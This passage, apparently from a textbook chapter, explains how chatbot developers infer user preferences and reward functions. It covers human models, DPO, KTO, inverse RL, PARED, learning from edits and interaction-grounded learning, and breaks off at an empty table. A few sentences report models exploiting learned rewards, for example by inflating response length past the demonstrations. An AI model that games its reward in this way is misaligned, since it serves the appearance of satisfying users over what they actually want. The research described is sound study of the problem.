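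The same thing can happen with a writing tool. Say the tool offers a user drafts of 600 and 500 words, and the user chooses the shorter. Suppose each extra hundred words lowers a draft's score by 1 point for a user who wants brevity and raises it by 1 point for a user who likes length. With β = 1 and the two types of user equally likely at the start, the choice raises the probability that this user wants brevity from 50% to 73%. If the developer's records wrongly list the options as 500, 300 and 100 words, the same choice instead lowers that probability from 50% to 2%.

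Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large option set. This is reasonable if the best option was really available, but it barely helps here. Adding the missing 600-word draft to the wrong list raises the probability of "wants brevity" to only 6%, because the list still contains two short drafts that the user never saw.

Chatbot developers have an advantage over the robot because they can log which drafts and buttons were on the screen. For example, a missing thumbs-up is not evidence about a user's preferences if the mobile version has no such button. Developers can't as easily log what users noticed, and a "make shorter" button that a user doesn't notice isn't in that user's option set.

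### Reading messages pragmatically

Words carry more information than clicks, partly because the speaker could have chosen different words. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot "Do not go into the water". A robot that stands still obeys the instruction, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said that. Linguists call this inference *pragmatic reasoning*, and it depends on treating a message as a choice from everything the person might have said. Similarly, an empty reply contains no jargon, but a user who asked a chatbot for less jargon would be unhappy with it.

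It is harder to tell how far a message reaches. "Make it shorter" may concern this answer or every answer. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a human model that allows for both:

P(message | reward) = α · P_action(message | reward) + (1 − α) · P_reward(message | reward).

The first term models the message as a way to get the best result now, and the second models it as a description of what the person likes in general. The coefficient α sets how "nearsighted" the speaker is, and the researchers fixed it at 0.5.

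The FLIGHTPREF dataset comes from a game between pairs of workers on Mechanical Turk. One worker received a set of preferences over eight features of a flight, such as its airline and price, and described the best of three flights to the other. In later rounds, the second worker could either guess which of three new flights the first would want or ask for another description. The pair scored more for correct guesses made without help. The dataset has 2,568 messages from 813 games. Some messages, such as "i like the flight that is $64", identify one flight and reveal little else, while "anything but american" would be useful in any round.

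The researchers tested how often the inferred preferences picked the right flight from three new ones, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. Accuracy was 52.8% when the model used only the flight that each message pointed to, 57.8% when it used only what the message said about the person's general tastes, and 59.1% with both. Leaving out the general tastes therefore lowered accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, while leaving out the choice of flight lowered it by only 1.3.

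The model learned most from people's wording in the early rounds, because people tended to mention their strongest preferences first and then repeat them. It kept learning from the flights they chose, which revealed preferences they never put into words. If the researchers had known which reading worked better for each message, accuracy would have reached 62.9%, which suggests that a fixed α is too crude.

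These results probably overstate how well the method would work with real users. The researchers tested it on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best. The players were describing preferences that someone had given them, and they were trying to win points by making those preferences clear, which a user complaining about a pasta recipe is not.

### Losses, gains and a reference point

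Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people judge risky outcomes. They compare each outcome with a reference point, feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and become less sensitive to differences between outcomes as those outcomes get further from the reference point.

In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues turned a simplified version of the theory into a training method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO). It needs only single responses marked as good or bad, so it can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without pairing them. It starts from the quantity ρ = log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], which is positive if the policy being trained gives a response more probability than the reference policy does. The value of each example is then

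- w₊ · σ(β · (ρ − z)) for a response marked good, and
- w₋ · σ(β · (z − ρ)) for a response marked bad.

Training raises the average value, which makes good responses more probable and bad ones less probable, relative to the reference point z. The method estimates z from how far the policy has moved from π₀ overall. The weights w₊ and w₋ can make losses count more than gains, though developers also use them to offset an imbalance between good and bad labels. Because σ flattens at both ends, a response far from the reference point has little influence on training. This partly protects against wrong labels, but correct labels that are hard to learn may also have little effect.

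Like Jeon and colleagues' account of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, KTO assumes that people judge a response against a reference point. But KTO calculates this point from the policies, without using the user's expectations. It also doesn't model who gives feedback, so the developer still has to correct for selection bias separately.

### Forgetful and mistaken users

People can act sensibly on false beliefs. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student misjudged the work and doesn't enjoy losing sleep over missed deadlines. A model that explains the late nights as a weakness for short-term rewards might even conclude that the student likes writing at night, and Shah and colleagues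 joke about an assistant that deletes the paper so that the student can enjoy rewriting it.

Chatbot users also misjudge what they want. For example, someone who asks for a two-line summary and then has to ask six follow-up questions may have underestimated how much detail they wanted. A model that assumes users are Boltzmann-rational and have accurate beliefs would still treat the original request as good evidence that this user prefers brevity.

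*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models limited memory as one source of false beliefs. A simulated person has to look at an object in one room, remember it, and walk to the matching end of a corridor. At each step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ. The person then forms beliefs from the remaining memories and chooses the best action given those beliefs.

Different values of θ produced recognisably different behaviour. With a perfect memory, the person looked once and went straight to the goal. At θ = 0.4 they looked for longer, and at θ = 0.7 they sometimes went back to check. A person who immediately forgot everything guessed without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory would have to explain the return trips as noise or a preference for the first room.

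The researchers also inferred people's memory from their behaviour. Their method tracks many candidate values of θ, each with guesses about what the person currently remembers, and gives more weight to the candidates that best predict the next action. The average error in θ fell by 90% within 45 steps. An assistant using these estimates mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful people where to go.

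All of this took place in simulation, and the method was given both the layout of the maze and the form of the memory model. A chatbot developer would have less precise knowledge of a user's situation and memory. The idea still applies to repeated questions, one of the most common kinds of feedback. When a user repeats a question that the model answered twenty messages ago, a labeller will probably count it as dissatisfaction. But the user may have forgotten the answer or never read it, and in that case the fix would be a reminder rather than a different kind of answer.

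### Users who try to steer the system

The user modelled so far reacts to a response without thinking about how the machine will learn from the reaction, but many people do think about this. Suppose a tool shows an average star rating, and four users have given a feature five stars. A fifth user who believes the feature deserves four stars should give it one, because that brings the average as close to four as possible, at 4.2. A developer who took the rating literally would think this user hated the feature.

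Sammie Katt and Samuel Kaski propose a human model for such users in a short paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They describe a user by three things: what the user wants, what the user thinks the system currently believes, and how the user values changes in those beliefs. The user then chooses feedback h with probability

P(h | preferences, history) ∝ exp(U(what the system would believe after h)),

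where U is high if those beliefs would serve the user well. This is Boltzmann rationality again, except that the options are now the beliefs that each piece of feedback would produce. It also means that feedback is no longer independent from one occasion to the next, because a user who thinks the system has already learned something has less reason to repeat it.

Katt and Kaski tested the idea on simulated users. In one task, a system asked users to score options so that it could find the one they liked best. Users who understood how the system learned could guide it to a good option faster than users who gave honest scores, while users who misunderstood the system could make the search go badly. In a second task, users chose which items to label for a recommender system. The system learned much more slowly when users labelled their favourites and near misses than when they labelled items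 at random, even though the first strategy seems sensible.

The benefit of steering therefore depends on how well users understand the system, and users of a commercial chatbot have little information about how it works. Some may believe that a thumbs-down changes the next answer, others that an engineer reads it, and others that nothing happens. The same click would need a different interpretation in each case. Katt and Kaski's inference method also assumes that the user's beliefs about the system are known, so a developer would have to find them out first. Telling users plainly what their feedback does might work better than modelling their guesses.

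### Learning the human model from data

Because people have so many possible biases, researchers may want a neural network to learn how people behave. This requires extra assumptions, since behaviour alone has been proved insufficient to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Shah and colleagues tried two. In one version, they first trained the network on some tasks where they knew what the person wanted. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal.

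One method trains a neural network to imitate planning. The network takes a map and a reward function and predicts what a person will do. After training, the method adjusts the reward function until the predicted behaviour matches what the person did.

Learning the person's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this hurt performance more than learning the biases helped, even when the machine had examples with known rewards. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning everything and building in what psychologists already know.

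Later work suggests that the trouble came partly from Shah and colleagues' method. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They used Shah and colleagues' test, which has six types of simulated person and a noisier version of each. In every case, the network came close to the best possible score and matched or beat the earlier method.

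It also worked on behaviour that no model of rational choice would explain. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, but the "person" only gestured towards the goal. Robots trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, on a scale where 0 means getting no closer to the goal and 1 means reaching it. Robots trained on the true rewards scored 0.903, and methods that imitated the gestures scored zero or less.

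This approach needs a lot of data. Schwarzer and colleagues trained on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true rewards. In another version of the task, where the demonstrations circled the wrong spot, cutting the training data to 80 tasks with 100 labelled situations each lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02. When the labels did not cover situations that a robot later reached, the inferred reward was sometimes easy to exploit.

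Nobody has a comparable record of chatbot users and their true preferences. A developer could create one as Lin and colleagues did, by assigning preferences to participants and recording how they react. But the method requires people to behave the same way in training and in deployment. Paid participants with assigned preferences may complain far more readily than someone using a chatbot at work, and a network trained on their reactions would overestimate how strongly silence indicates that a user is satisfied.

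Another option is to predict feedback without trying to explain it. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains assistants to anticipate the user's next reply and revise their drafts before sending them. In mathematics, coding and writing tasks, this improved the revisions and reduced how much users had to contribute, although all the users were simulated. But predicting replies accurately is not the same as inferring a reward function, because an assistant could learn that a certain kind of answer brings no complaints without learning whether users liked it or had given up.

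For now, a simple human model with a few measured quantities is probably more practical than a large learned one. The effort of complaining is a good one to measure, because a developer can estimate it by asking a random sample of silent users what they thought. In the example above, the model that sets this effort to zero implies that 12% of silent users wanted a shorter answer, and the model that sets it to 3 implies 42%. If about 40% of those surveyed say the answer was too long, the developer can rule out the first model. The survey needs a good response rate, because people who ignore the feedback buttons may also ignore the survey.

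## Estimating a reward function shared by all users

Given a human model, a developer can search for the single reward function that best explains all users' behavior. For a language model, that function has to score any text in any conversation, so it is nearly always a neural network. Developers usually start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, because it can also be solved for the reward given a policy.

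### Reading a reward off a policy

Solving the KL-penalty formula, π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ), for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + λ · log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) over all possible responses. A response has a high reward if training made it more probable. In the email example with λ = 1, training raised the polite response from 0.6 to 0.803 and lowered the blunt one from 0.4 to 0.197. The logarithms of the two ratios are 0.29 and −0.71. They differ by 1, which is exactly the difference between the original rewards.

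Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when a developer compares two responses to the same prompt. When the prompts differ, the Z(x) terms remain, so the developer can't tell from the policy alone whether a good email is worth more than a good recipe.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula to avoid training a separate reward model. It substitutes the formula into the Bradley–Terry model:

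P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(λ · log [π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − λ · log [π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)]).

The developer then trains the policy to make the recorded preferences probable, and the reward stays implicit in the policy.

The formula holds exactly only for a fully optimised policy, and DPO doesn't enforce that condition. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and people prefer the first to the second. RLHF moves all the probability to the first response. DPO's objective is equally high if the policy moves most of the probability to the third, which nobody has judged. They also found that, on a benchmark called RewardBench, the reward implicit in a DPO policy ranked the better of two responses higher 51% of the time on average, compared with 71% for an explicit reward model trained on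 preferences.

### Alternating between reward and policy

Developers usually have a collection of texts rather than an optimal policy. *Maximum-likelihood IRL* selects the reward function whose best policy would be most likely to produce those texts. The closely related *maximum-entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, selects the most random policy that matches people's behaviour on chosen features, such as average length. The two methods give the same answer if the reward is a weighted sum of those features.

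The log-probability of a person's text y changes with the reward model's parameters as follows:

∇ log π(y|x) = (1/λ) · [∇r(x, y) − the average of ∇r(x, y′) over the policy's own responses y′].

Each update therefore raises the reward of what people wrote and lowers the reward of what the model would have written. Suppose people answer the professor politely 90% of the time. At first both responses have the same reward and the model is polite 60% of the time, so the update raises the reward of the polite response. When the difference in reward reaches 1, the model is polite 80% of the time, still below 90%. At a difference of 1.79 it reaches 90%, the two terms cancel, and learning stops.

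Nobody can average over every possible text, so Zeng and colleagues describe an approximation that alternates between the two models:

1. Sample a response from the current policy for each prompt that a person has answered.
2. Train the reward model to score the person's response above the sampled one.
3. Train the policy on the new reward, with a KL penalty.
4. Repeat with fresh samples.

This resembles RLHF, except that the person's text always counts as the preferred one, and the reward model keeps changing as the policy improves.

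Sun and van der Schaar describe a related family of methods in which a classifier, or *discriminator*, learns to tell people's texts from the model's. If D is the probability it gives that a person wrote the text, the reward is log D − log(1 − D). For the best possible classifier, this equals the logarithm of the ratio of how often people write the text to how often the model does. Training on this reward mainly penalises the model for writing things that people wouldn't, whereas supervised fine-tuning, the language-model version of behaviour cloning, mainly penalises it for giving low probability to things that people do write. A fine-tuned model therefore tends to spread probability over everything in the data, including the parts a developer would rather drop.

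### Benefits and costs compared with imitation

The classic argument for the extra work is that a cloned policy's mistakes compound, because each one takes it further from the recorded situations. Sun and van der Schaar cite a result that the worst-case number of errors grows with the square of the task's length, but only in proportion to the length if the learner practises on its own attempts and an expert corrects them. IRL also lets the model practise on its own attempts, with the reward model in place of the expert.

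This argument may be weaker for text than for robots. Zeng and colleagues point to newer work in which the guarantees for cloning do not worsen with sequence length if training minimises the loss exactly. Training a neural network doesn't do that, and nobody seems to know how much this matters.

Their experiment favours IRL. They took a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on the UltraChat dataset, and applied IRL to the same data. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, rose from 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two. SPIN, which like DPO represents the reward implicitly through the policy, reached 6.16 and then fell to 3.29. So supervised fine-tuning had not extracted all the information in the demonstrations. But another language model generated UltraChat, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning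 from people.

An explicit reward can also rank several candidate responses while the model is in use, with no further training. However, this approach requires a second network in memory, new samples in every round, and a reinforcement learning step that can be unstable. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to alternating between reward and policy updates. If the policy never tries a certain kind of answer, they argue, the reward model never learns to reward it. They propose learning the reward from expert data alone, so that people can inspect it, correct it and reuse it with other models. This is a position paper without experiments, but the complaint is reasonable, since a company that replaces its model every few months would rather not infer its users' preferences from scratch each time.

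### PARED: a reward made of eight features

A classifier will use any difference between people's texts and the model's, even one unrelated to quality. If people's emails end with "Sent from my phone", a reward model may score emails higher for ending that way. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) limit this problem by reducing each response to eight numbers. Two are a language model's ratings of the response's helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, five describe its mix of topics, and one is its length. They call the method PARED, for Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations.

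The discriminator is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all, and the reward is log D. A developer can read the coefficients to see what earns a high reward. But PARED can't learn anything the features leave out. A response that matches the demonstrations on all eight features gets the same reward as they do, even if it is wrong in some other way.

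The researchers took 2,000 prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-5.1 answer each one twice, once for an adult and once for a child. They used these answers as demonstrations and fitted a separate discriminator for each audience. In the first test, the discriminators learned to tell the demonstrations from a smaller model's responses. The discriminator for adults scored a random demonstration higher than a random response from the smaller model 83% of the time, and the one for children did so 91% of the time.

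Using those scores to choose the best of 16 candidate responses helped only a little. An *LLM judge*, a language model that decides which of two responses is better, preferred the chosen response to a random other candidate in 58.2% of decided cases. The figure for adults was 54.1%, which is compatible with no benefit. The 16 candidates were often similar, which may have limited the benefit.

Training on the reward worked better. The table shows how often, leaving out ties, the judge preferred each trained version of Qwen2.5-3B (a small open model) to the original.

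| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, demonstrations against the model's responses | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED did worse than supervised fine-tuning when used in its place, but it helped when applied afterwards. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than fine-tuning alone whether it replaced fine-tuning or followed it, at about 65% compared with 58%. After fine-tuning, pushing the plain ratings as high as possible made the model worse. PARED uses the same ratings as features but pushes them towards their levels in the demonstrations, which improved the model.

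That advantage didn't carry over to a second model, Gemma 3-4B, where PARED after fine-tuning won 61.8% of comparisons and maximising the ratings won 75.9%. Matching the demonstrations also doesn't fully explain why PARED works. The Qwen model's features moved closer to the demonstrations when training started from the original model, but further away when training started from the fine-tuned model, which produced the best results.

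One policy served both adults and children. A marker in the prompt identified the audience, and the matching discriminator supplied the reward. The final Qwen model improved for both groups, beating the original in 80.1% of comparisons for adults and 91.5% for children. When a young user asked how to use a pipe and then an animal as a weapon, the original model eventually listed ways to fight with a pipe. The PARED model refused and suggested exercise, writing down the anger or talking to an adult. The same approach could serve any groups that a developer can label in advance, such as free and business users, but it doesn't discover the groups or infer what an individual wants.

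The readable coefficients were useful when training went wrong. In one run, the researchers fitted the discriminators once and then froze them. Both gave positive weight to length, and the model exploited this by increasing its average response from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the frozen discriminators scored the model's responses above the demonstrations 92% of the time, yet the judge preferred the trained model to the original in only 58.1% of cases. Refitting the discriminators during training kept responses near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% result. Removing length from the features gave 83.7%, even with frozen discriminators. A developer who finds a feature like this may do best to remove it.

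Despite the paper's title, the system imitated GPT-5.1 rather than humans, and all the win rates come from a single LLM judge.

### Recovering a reward that is already known

Researchers can test the method on a model whose reward they chose, though they can't check an inferred reward against what users truly want. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models with RLHF to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover a reward from the models' behaviour by pairing non-toxic text from the trained models with toxic text from the untrained ones, and fitting a reward that scored the non-toxic text higher by a margin.

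The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the model with 70 million parameters and 88.52% for the one with 410 million. The researchers then used each reward to train a fresh model. For the smaller size, the chance of toxic output fell from 12.4% before RLHF to 6.7% with the original reward and 6.2% with the recovered one. For the larger size, it fell only slightly, from 23.7% to 22.2% with the original reward and 22.3% with the recovered one.

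IRL recovered a poor reward function when the original RLHF had gone badly, because it reproduces whatever is in the behaviour it learns from, including the faults. For the smaller model, the recovered reward's accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, and training on that reward raised toxicity to 16.5%.

The exercise shows that behaviour can be enough to rebuild a usable reward, at least for one simple property. It is weaker evidence that IRL can reveal an unknown goal, because the researchers sorted the training pairs by toxicity and so knew which property to look for. The accuracy figures also measure agreement with toxicity labels rather than with the original reward. The recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the original did, and several quite different reward functions did about equally well.

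### Edits as demonstrations and comparisons

Most of this work uses expert demonstrations, which are complete, good answers written as training examples. Users of a deployed chatbot rarely write these, but a developer can also train a reward model on their reactions.

Edits come closest to demonstrations, since the user's final text can serve as one. The final text can also be compared with the draft, so an edit log already contains both texts that the alternating procedure needs in its second step. But the drafts come from the policy in use when the edits were made, so the developer still has to sample new responses once the policy changes.

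*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* works out when each use of an edit is justified. The paper models users as editing one text into another k times as often as the reverse when the ideal policy is k times as likely to write the second text as the first. For example, if the ideal policy writes the polite email with probability 0.8 and the blunt one with probability 0.2, users turn blunt drafts into polite ones four times as often as the reverse. Under this assumption, before-and-after pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model, which justifies training on them with DPO.

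How well imitating the edited texts works depends on how thoroughly people edit. If users turn any draft into the ideal response with probability at least γ, the edited texts are provably at most (1 − γ) times as far from the ideal policy as the drafts were. For example, if users produce the ideal response at least half the time, whatever the draft, perfect imitation closes at least half of the gap. If they fix only one sentence and stop, it closes very little. Learning from comparisons between drafts and edits doesn't have this weakness, because a partly improved text is still better than the draft, but it requires data that cover the responses the new policy will give.

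The experiments used a language model as the user. As a thorough editor, it applied all of its hidden preferences, such as "bullet points" and "brief". As a partial editor, it applied a few at a time. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then tested it on 200 new tasks, always with a thorough editor. The table shows how much editing the responses still needed as a share of their length, so lower is better.

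| Method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the final text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on before and after | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Train several policies, then choose by live edits | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

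As the theory predicts, imitation of summaries worked for thorough editors and was almost useless for partial ones. Neither imitation nor DPO was reliable alone, and DPO made summaries worse in one case. Combining their objectives cut the editing of summaries by more than half. The last method tries all the trained policies on real requests and gradually favours the one whose drafts need the least editing. It was seldom the best method but always close to it, which matters to a developer who doesn't know how thoroughly users edit.

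A long edit may also mix improvements with changes that don't matter. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the passages they disliked and explained why. A model then rewrote those passages one by one, and each step became a separate comparison. This worked better than ordinary comparisons of two responses or comparing the original with a full rewrite. The feedback came from annotators rather than users, but a writing tool that records the order of changes could split users' edits in a similar way.

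Unlike the simulated edits, real ones can also add facts. If the student replaces "[new deadline]" in a drafted email with "Friday", training the model to imitate that edit teaches it to invent deadlines. A developer has to filter out such changes before treating an edit as evidence of a shared preference. The developer also has to filter out changes that reflect personal taste, which is why some systems instead turn each user's edits into a description of what that user likes.

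### Signals whose meaning nobody has defined

A user who edits a text presumably prefers the new version to the old one, but a pause, a heart or a reply of "ok" provides no such comparison. In *interaction-grounded learning*, the learner tries to infer what such signals mean while it learns how to act. It sees a situation, takes an action and receives feedback, but never a reward. It therefore has to learn a policy together with a *reward decoder*, which translates feedback into reward.

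Tengyang Xie and colleagues, who introduced the idea in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), prove that it can work under three assumptions:

- The feedback carries information about the hidden reward.
- Once the reward is known, the feedback doesn't depend on the situation or the action.
- Random actions seldom earn a reward.

The last assumption lets the learner work out which signal indicates success. Suppose a chatbot picks answer styles at random and pleases users 20% of the time. Pleased users reply "ok" in 90% of cases and displeased users in 10%, and otherwise they rephrase the question. "Ok" then follows 26% of answers. The learner doesn't know beforehand what "ok" means, but because success is rare and "ok" is the rarer signal, the learner correctly infers that "ok" indicates success.

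The same reasoning fails for a good chatbot. If random styles please users 70% of the time, "ok" appears after 66% of answers and rephrasing after 34%. Because rephrasing is the rarer signal, the learner would treat it as approval and learn to make users rephrase. Developers whose model is already decent would need another way to determine which signal indicates approval.

The independence assumption is also too strong for conversation, because people's replies usually mention what the model said. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) relaxes it for feedback that contains the action. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) allows different people to express the same satisfaction differently, and gives the first guarantees that a learner's loss per round shrinks towards zero in that setting. Its method predicts the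 learner's action from the feedback. If only one action in ten pleases a user, positive feedback identifies that action, while negative feedback leaves nine candidates. Feedback that makes the action easy to predict is therefore probably a reward.

Jessica Maghakian and Akanksha Saran explain an earlier personalised version, IGL-P, in AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023). The original method had only two hidden states, happy and unhappy, so it could mistake a rare sign of distress for a rare sign of delight. In their example, a dog shakes with fear at a lawnmower, and a learner that has seldom seen the dog shake would run the lawnmower more often. IGL-P adds a neutral state and uses a few labelled examples to tell distress from delight. It also learns which signals are rare for each kind of user, since a wagging tail means different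 things from a dog and a cat.

In image recommendations for Microsoft Windows users, IGL-P received as much positive feedback as the existing system and less negative feedback. Engineers had tuned the existing system's reward by hand over many years. In a second test, on data about emoji reactions to Facebook news pages, earlier versions of Facebook's reward formula served some types of reader much better than others, while IGL-P served them all about equally well.

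*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with several steps, where the reward comes at the end. Such tasks are closer to a conversation, but the method doesn't yet handle feedback that arrives partway through, as most complaints to a chatbot do.

A recommender also picks from a fixed list of items, whereas a language model can write almost anything. In a small share of conversations, a chatbot developer could narrow the choice by picking at random between a few styles of answer, such as short and long. The developer could then label a few hundred reactions by hand to learn which signals indicate success, and wouldn't have to assume that success is rare.

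## Inferring one user's preferences and asking when unsure

A shared reward function gives a pasta recipe with cheese the same score whoever asks for it, so the vegan user will have to keep correcting the chatbot unless it keeps a separate estimate of their preferences. A developer could fine-tune a copy of the model for each user, but that is expensive with millions of users and could undo the effects of the original model's safety testing. The methods below leave the language model's weights unchanged and store the estimate elsewhere.

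### A description in words

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced CIPHER, which turns a user's edits into written instructions for next time. Suppose the student asks a writing assistant for an email to a friend. CIPHER then does the following:

1. It finds the earlier requests most similar to this one and merges the descriptions stored with them into one, such as "informal, short".
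2. It puts that description in the prompt and writes the email.
3. The student edits the email, and CIPHER counts the tokens they inserted, deleted or replaced.
4. If the edit was tiny, CIPHER stores the same description with the new request. Otherwise it asks the language model what preference would explain the edit, and stores the answer.

Because the first step uses only similar requests, the student can have one description of their preferences for friends and another for professors. The last step counts an unedited draft as approved, although the student may not always approve of it.

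The researchers tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The simulated user's preferences depended on the source of the text. For example, it preferred bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling aimed at young children for news articles. CIPHER had no access to the sources or the preferences, but its drafts needed less editing in total than those of the methods it was compared with.

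A single guess at the reason for an edit is often too general, so PROSE, a method from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), makes several. It takes a text the user wrote, produces its own version from the current description of the user's preferences, compares the two, revises the description and tries again. It then splits the description into parts such as "use emojis", scores each part against the user's earlier texts from −2 (contradicts) to +2 (confirms), and drops the parts with a low average. The same researchers' earlier *PREDICT* (2024) used a cut-off of 0.25 and required at least two examples before dropping a part, so that one bad score from the language model couldn't erase a real preference.

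PROSE improved on CIPHER's writing by 33%, and PREDICT by 41%. PREDICT also did 66% better than behaviour cloning on a non-writing task, in which simulated people on a small grid picked up objects of certain colours and shapes. Adding PROSE to a prompt that already contained the user's own texts improved the results by at most 9%. A developer who has such texts may therefore get most of the benefit by pasting them into the prompt, though the user then has no description of their preferences to read or change.

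Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also found a weakness in CIPHER's test. More accurate inferences were correlated with less editing, but only at −0.43. Two drafts from the same description can differ a lot, and the simulated user either accepted a draft or edited it, so a draft that met 65% of the preferences could score as well as one that met them all. In their replacement test, the user and the assistant write separately, and a language model checks the assistant's text for each preference. The correlation was stronger, at 0.73, but this test requires complete texts written by the user, which a chatbot seldom gets.

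### A summary that conditions a reward model

A developer can also give the description to a reward model, which then scores a response for a particular kind of person. If z is a text about the user, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(y₁ over y₂ | z) = σ(r(x, y₁ | z) − r(x, y₂ | z)).

Deciding what to put in z is difficult. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents PLUS, a method in which a language model learns to write summaries that help the reward model predict the user's choices. Suppose the student chose a short answer over a long one. The reward model might assign that choice a probability of 0.5 when given the summary "asks about coursework" and 0.8 when given "wants short answers". The summariser's reward is the logarithm of this probability, −0.69 for the first summary and −0.22 for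 the second, so reinforcement learning makes summaries like the second more common. The reward model then trains on the new summaries, and training continues to alternate between the two models.

In one test, half of the simulated users preferred to read about cats and half about dogs. An untrained summariser wrote that a user liked "affectionate and playful qualities" in pets, while the trained one wrote that the user wanted information about cats.

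In a harder test, some users valued helpfulness and others honesty. A shared reward model predicted 58% of their choices and PLUS predicted 69%, as many as a reward model that was given each user's true priority. Representing each user as a list of 512 numbers instead of a text summary did no better than the shared model. Summaries from GPT-4o, which is much larger than the PLUS summariser but wasn't trained for this task, reached only 59%, so the training mattered more than the summariser's size.

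Real people were much harder to predict. The test used PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from 75 countries, and involved predicting each person's choices in a sixth conversation from the first five. PLUS was right 62.9% of the time and the shared model 59.8%. PLUS did poorly on people who were not in the training data. Even so, when GPT-4o received PLUS summaries of 308 new people, its responses beat its usual ones in 72% of comparisons. A reward model trained on participants' survey answers about their preferences scored the responses, so the people themselves may not have agreed.

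### A direction in the model's activations

Some preferences are hard to summarise. A user might keep asking for missing steps in a derivation without ever stating a general rule. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, infer such preferences without putting them into words. They start from the premise that people intervene to get a response they expect to prefer. If R is the user's satisfaction, then on average

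E[R(response after feedback) − R(response before feedback)] > 0.

This may not always hold, because the model may misunderstand or the user may have moved on to the next part of the task.

While a language model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. The most successful version of UPSHIFT averages the activations over the first response in a conversation and over the last response, then subtracts the first average from the second. It then averages these differences over all the user's conversations. Suppose there were only two activations, one for brevity and one for topic. One conversation might shift them by (2, 3) and another by (2, −3). The average is (2, 0), which keeps the shift in brevity and cancels the shifts in topic. When the user asks something new, UPSHIFT adds a multiple of this average to the activations as the model writes.

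The researchers built 40 simulated users from public LinkedIn profiles, gave each of them 60 conversations, and tested the result on new topics. An LLM judge with access to the user's profile compared the responses, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The best setting raised the rating from 1364 to 1605 for Qwen3-8B and from 1342 to 1592 for the larger Qwen3-32B. Under the standard Elo formula, a gap of that size corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons.

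For five of the users, the researchers also tried directions taken from other people. The user's own direction did better by only 32 to 105 points, depending on the model and the setting. That is less than half of the overall gain, which suggests much of the improvement came from changes most of these users would have liked.

A single direction also can't represent a preference that varies by task, such as "short for emails but thorough for proofs". The method needs access to the model's activations, and a developer may have to re-estimate every user's direction after updating the model.

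### Letting users correct the inference

| Representation | Data it needs | Can the user read it? | Can the user correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
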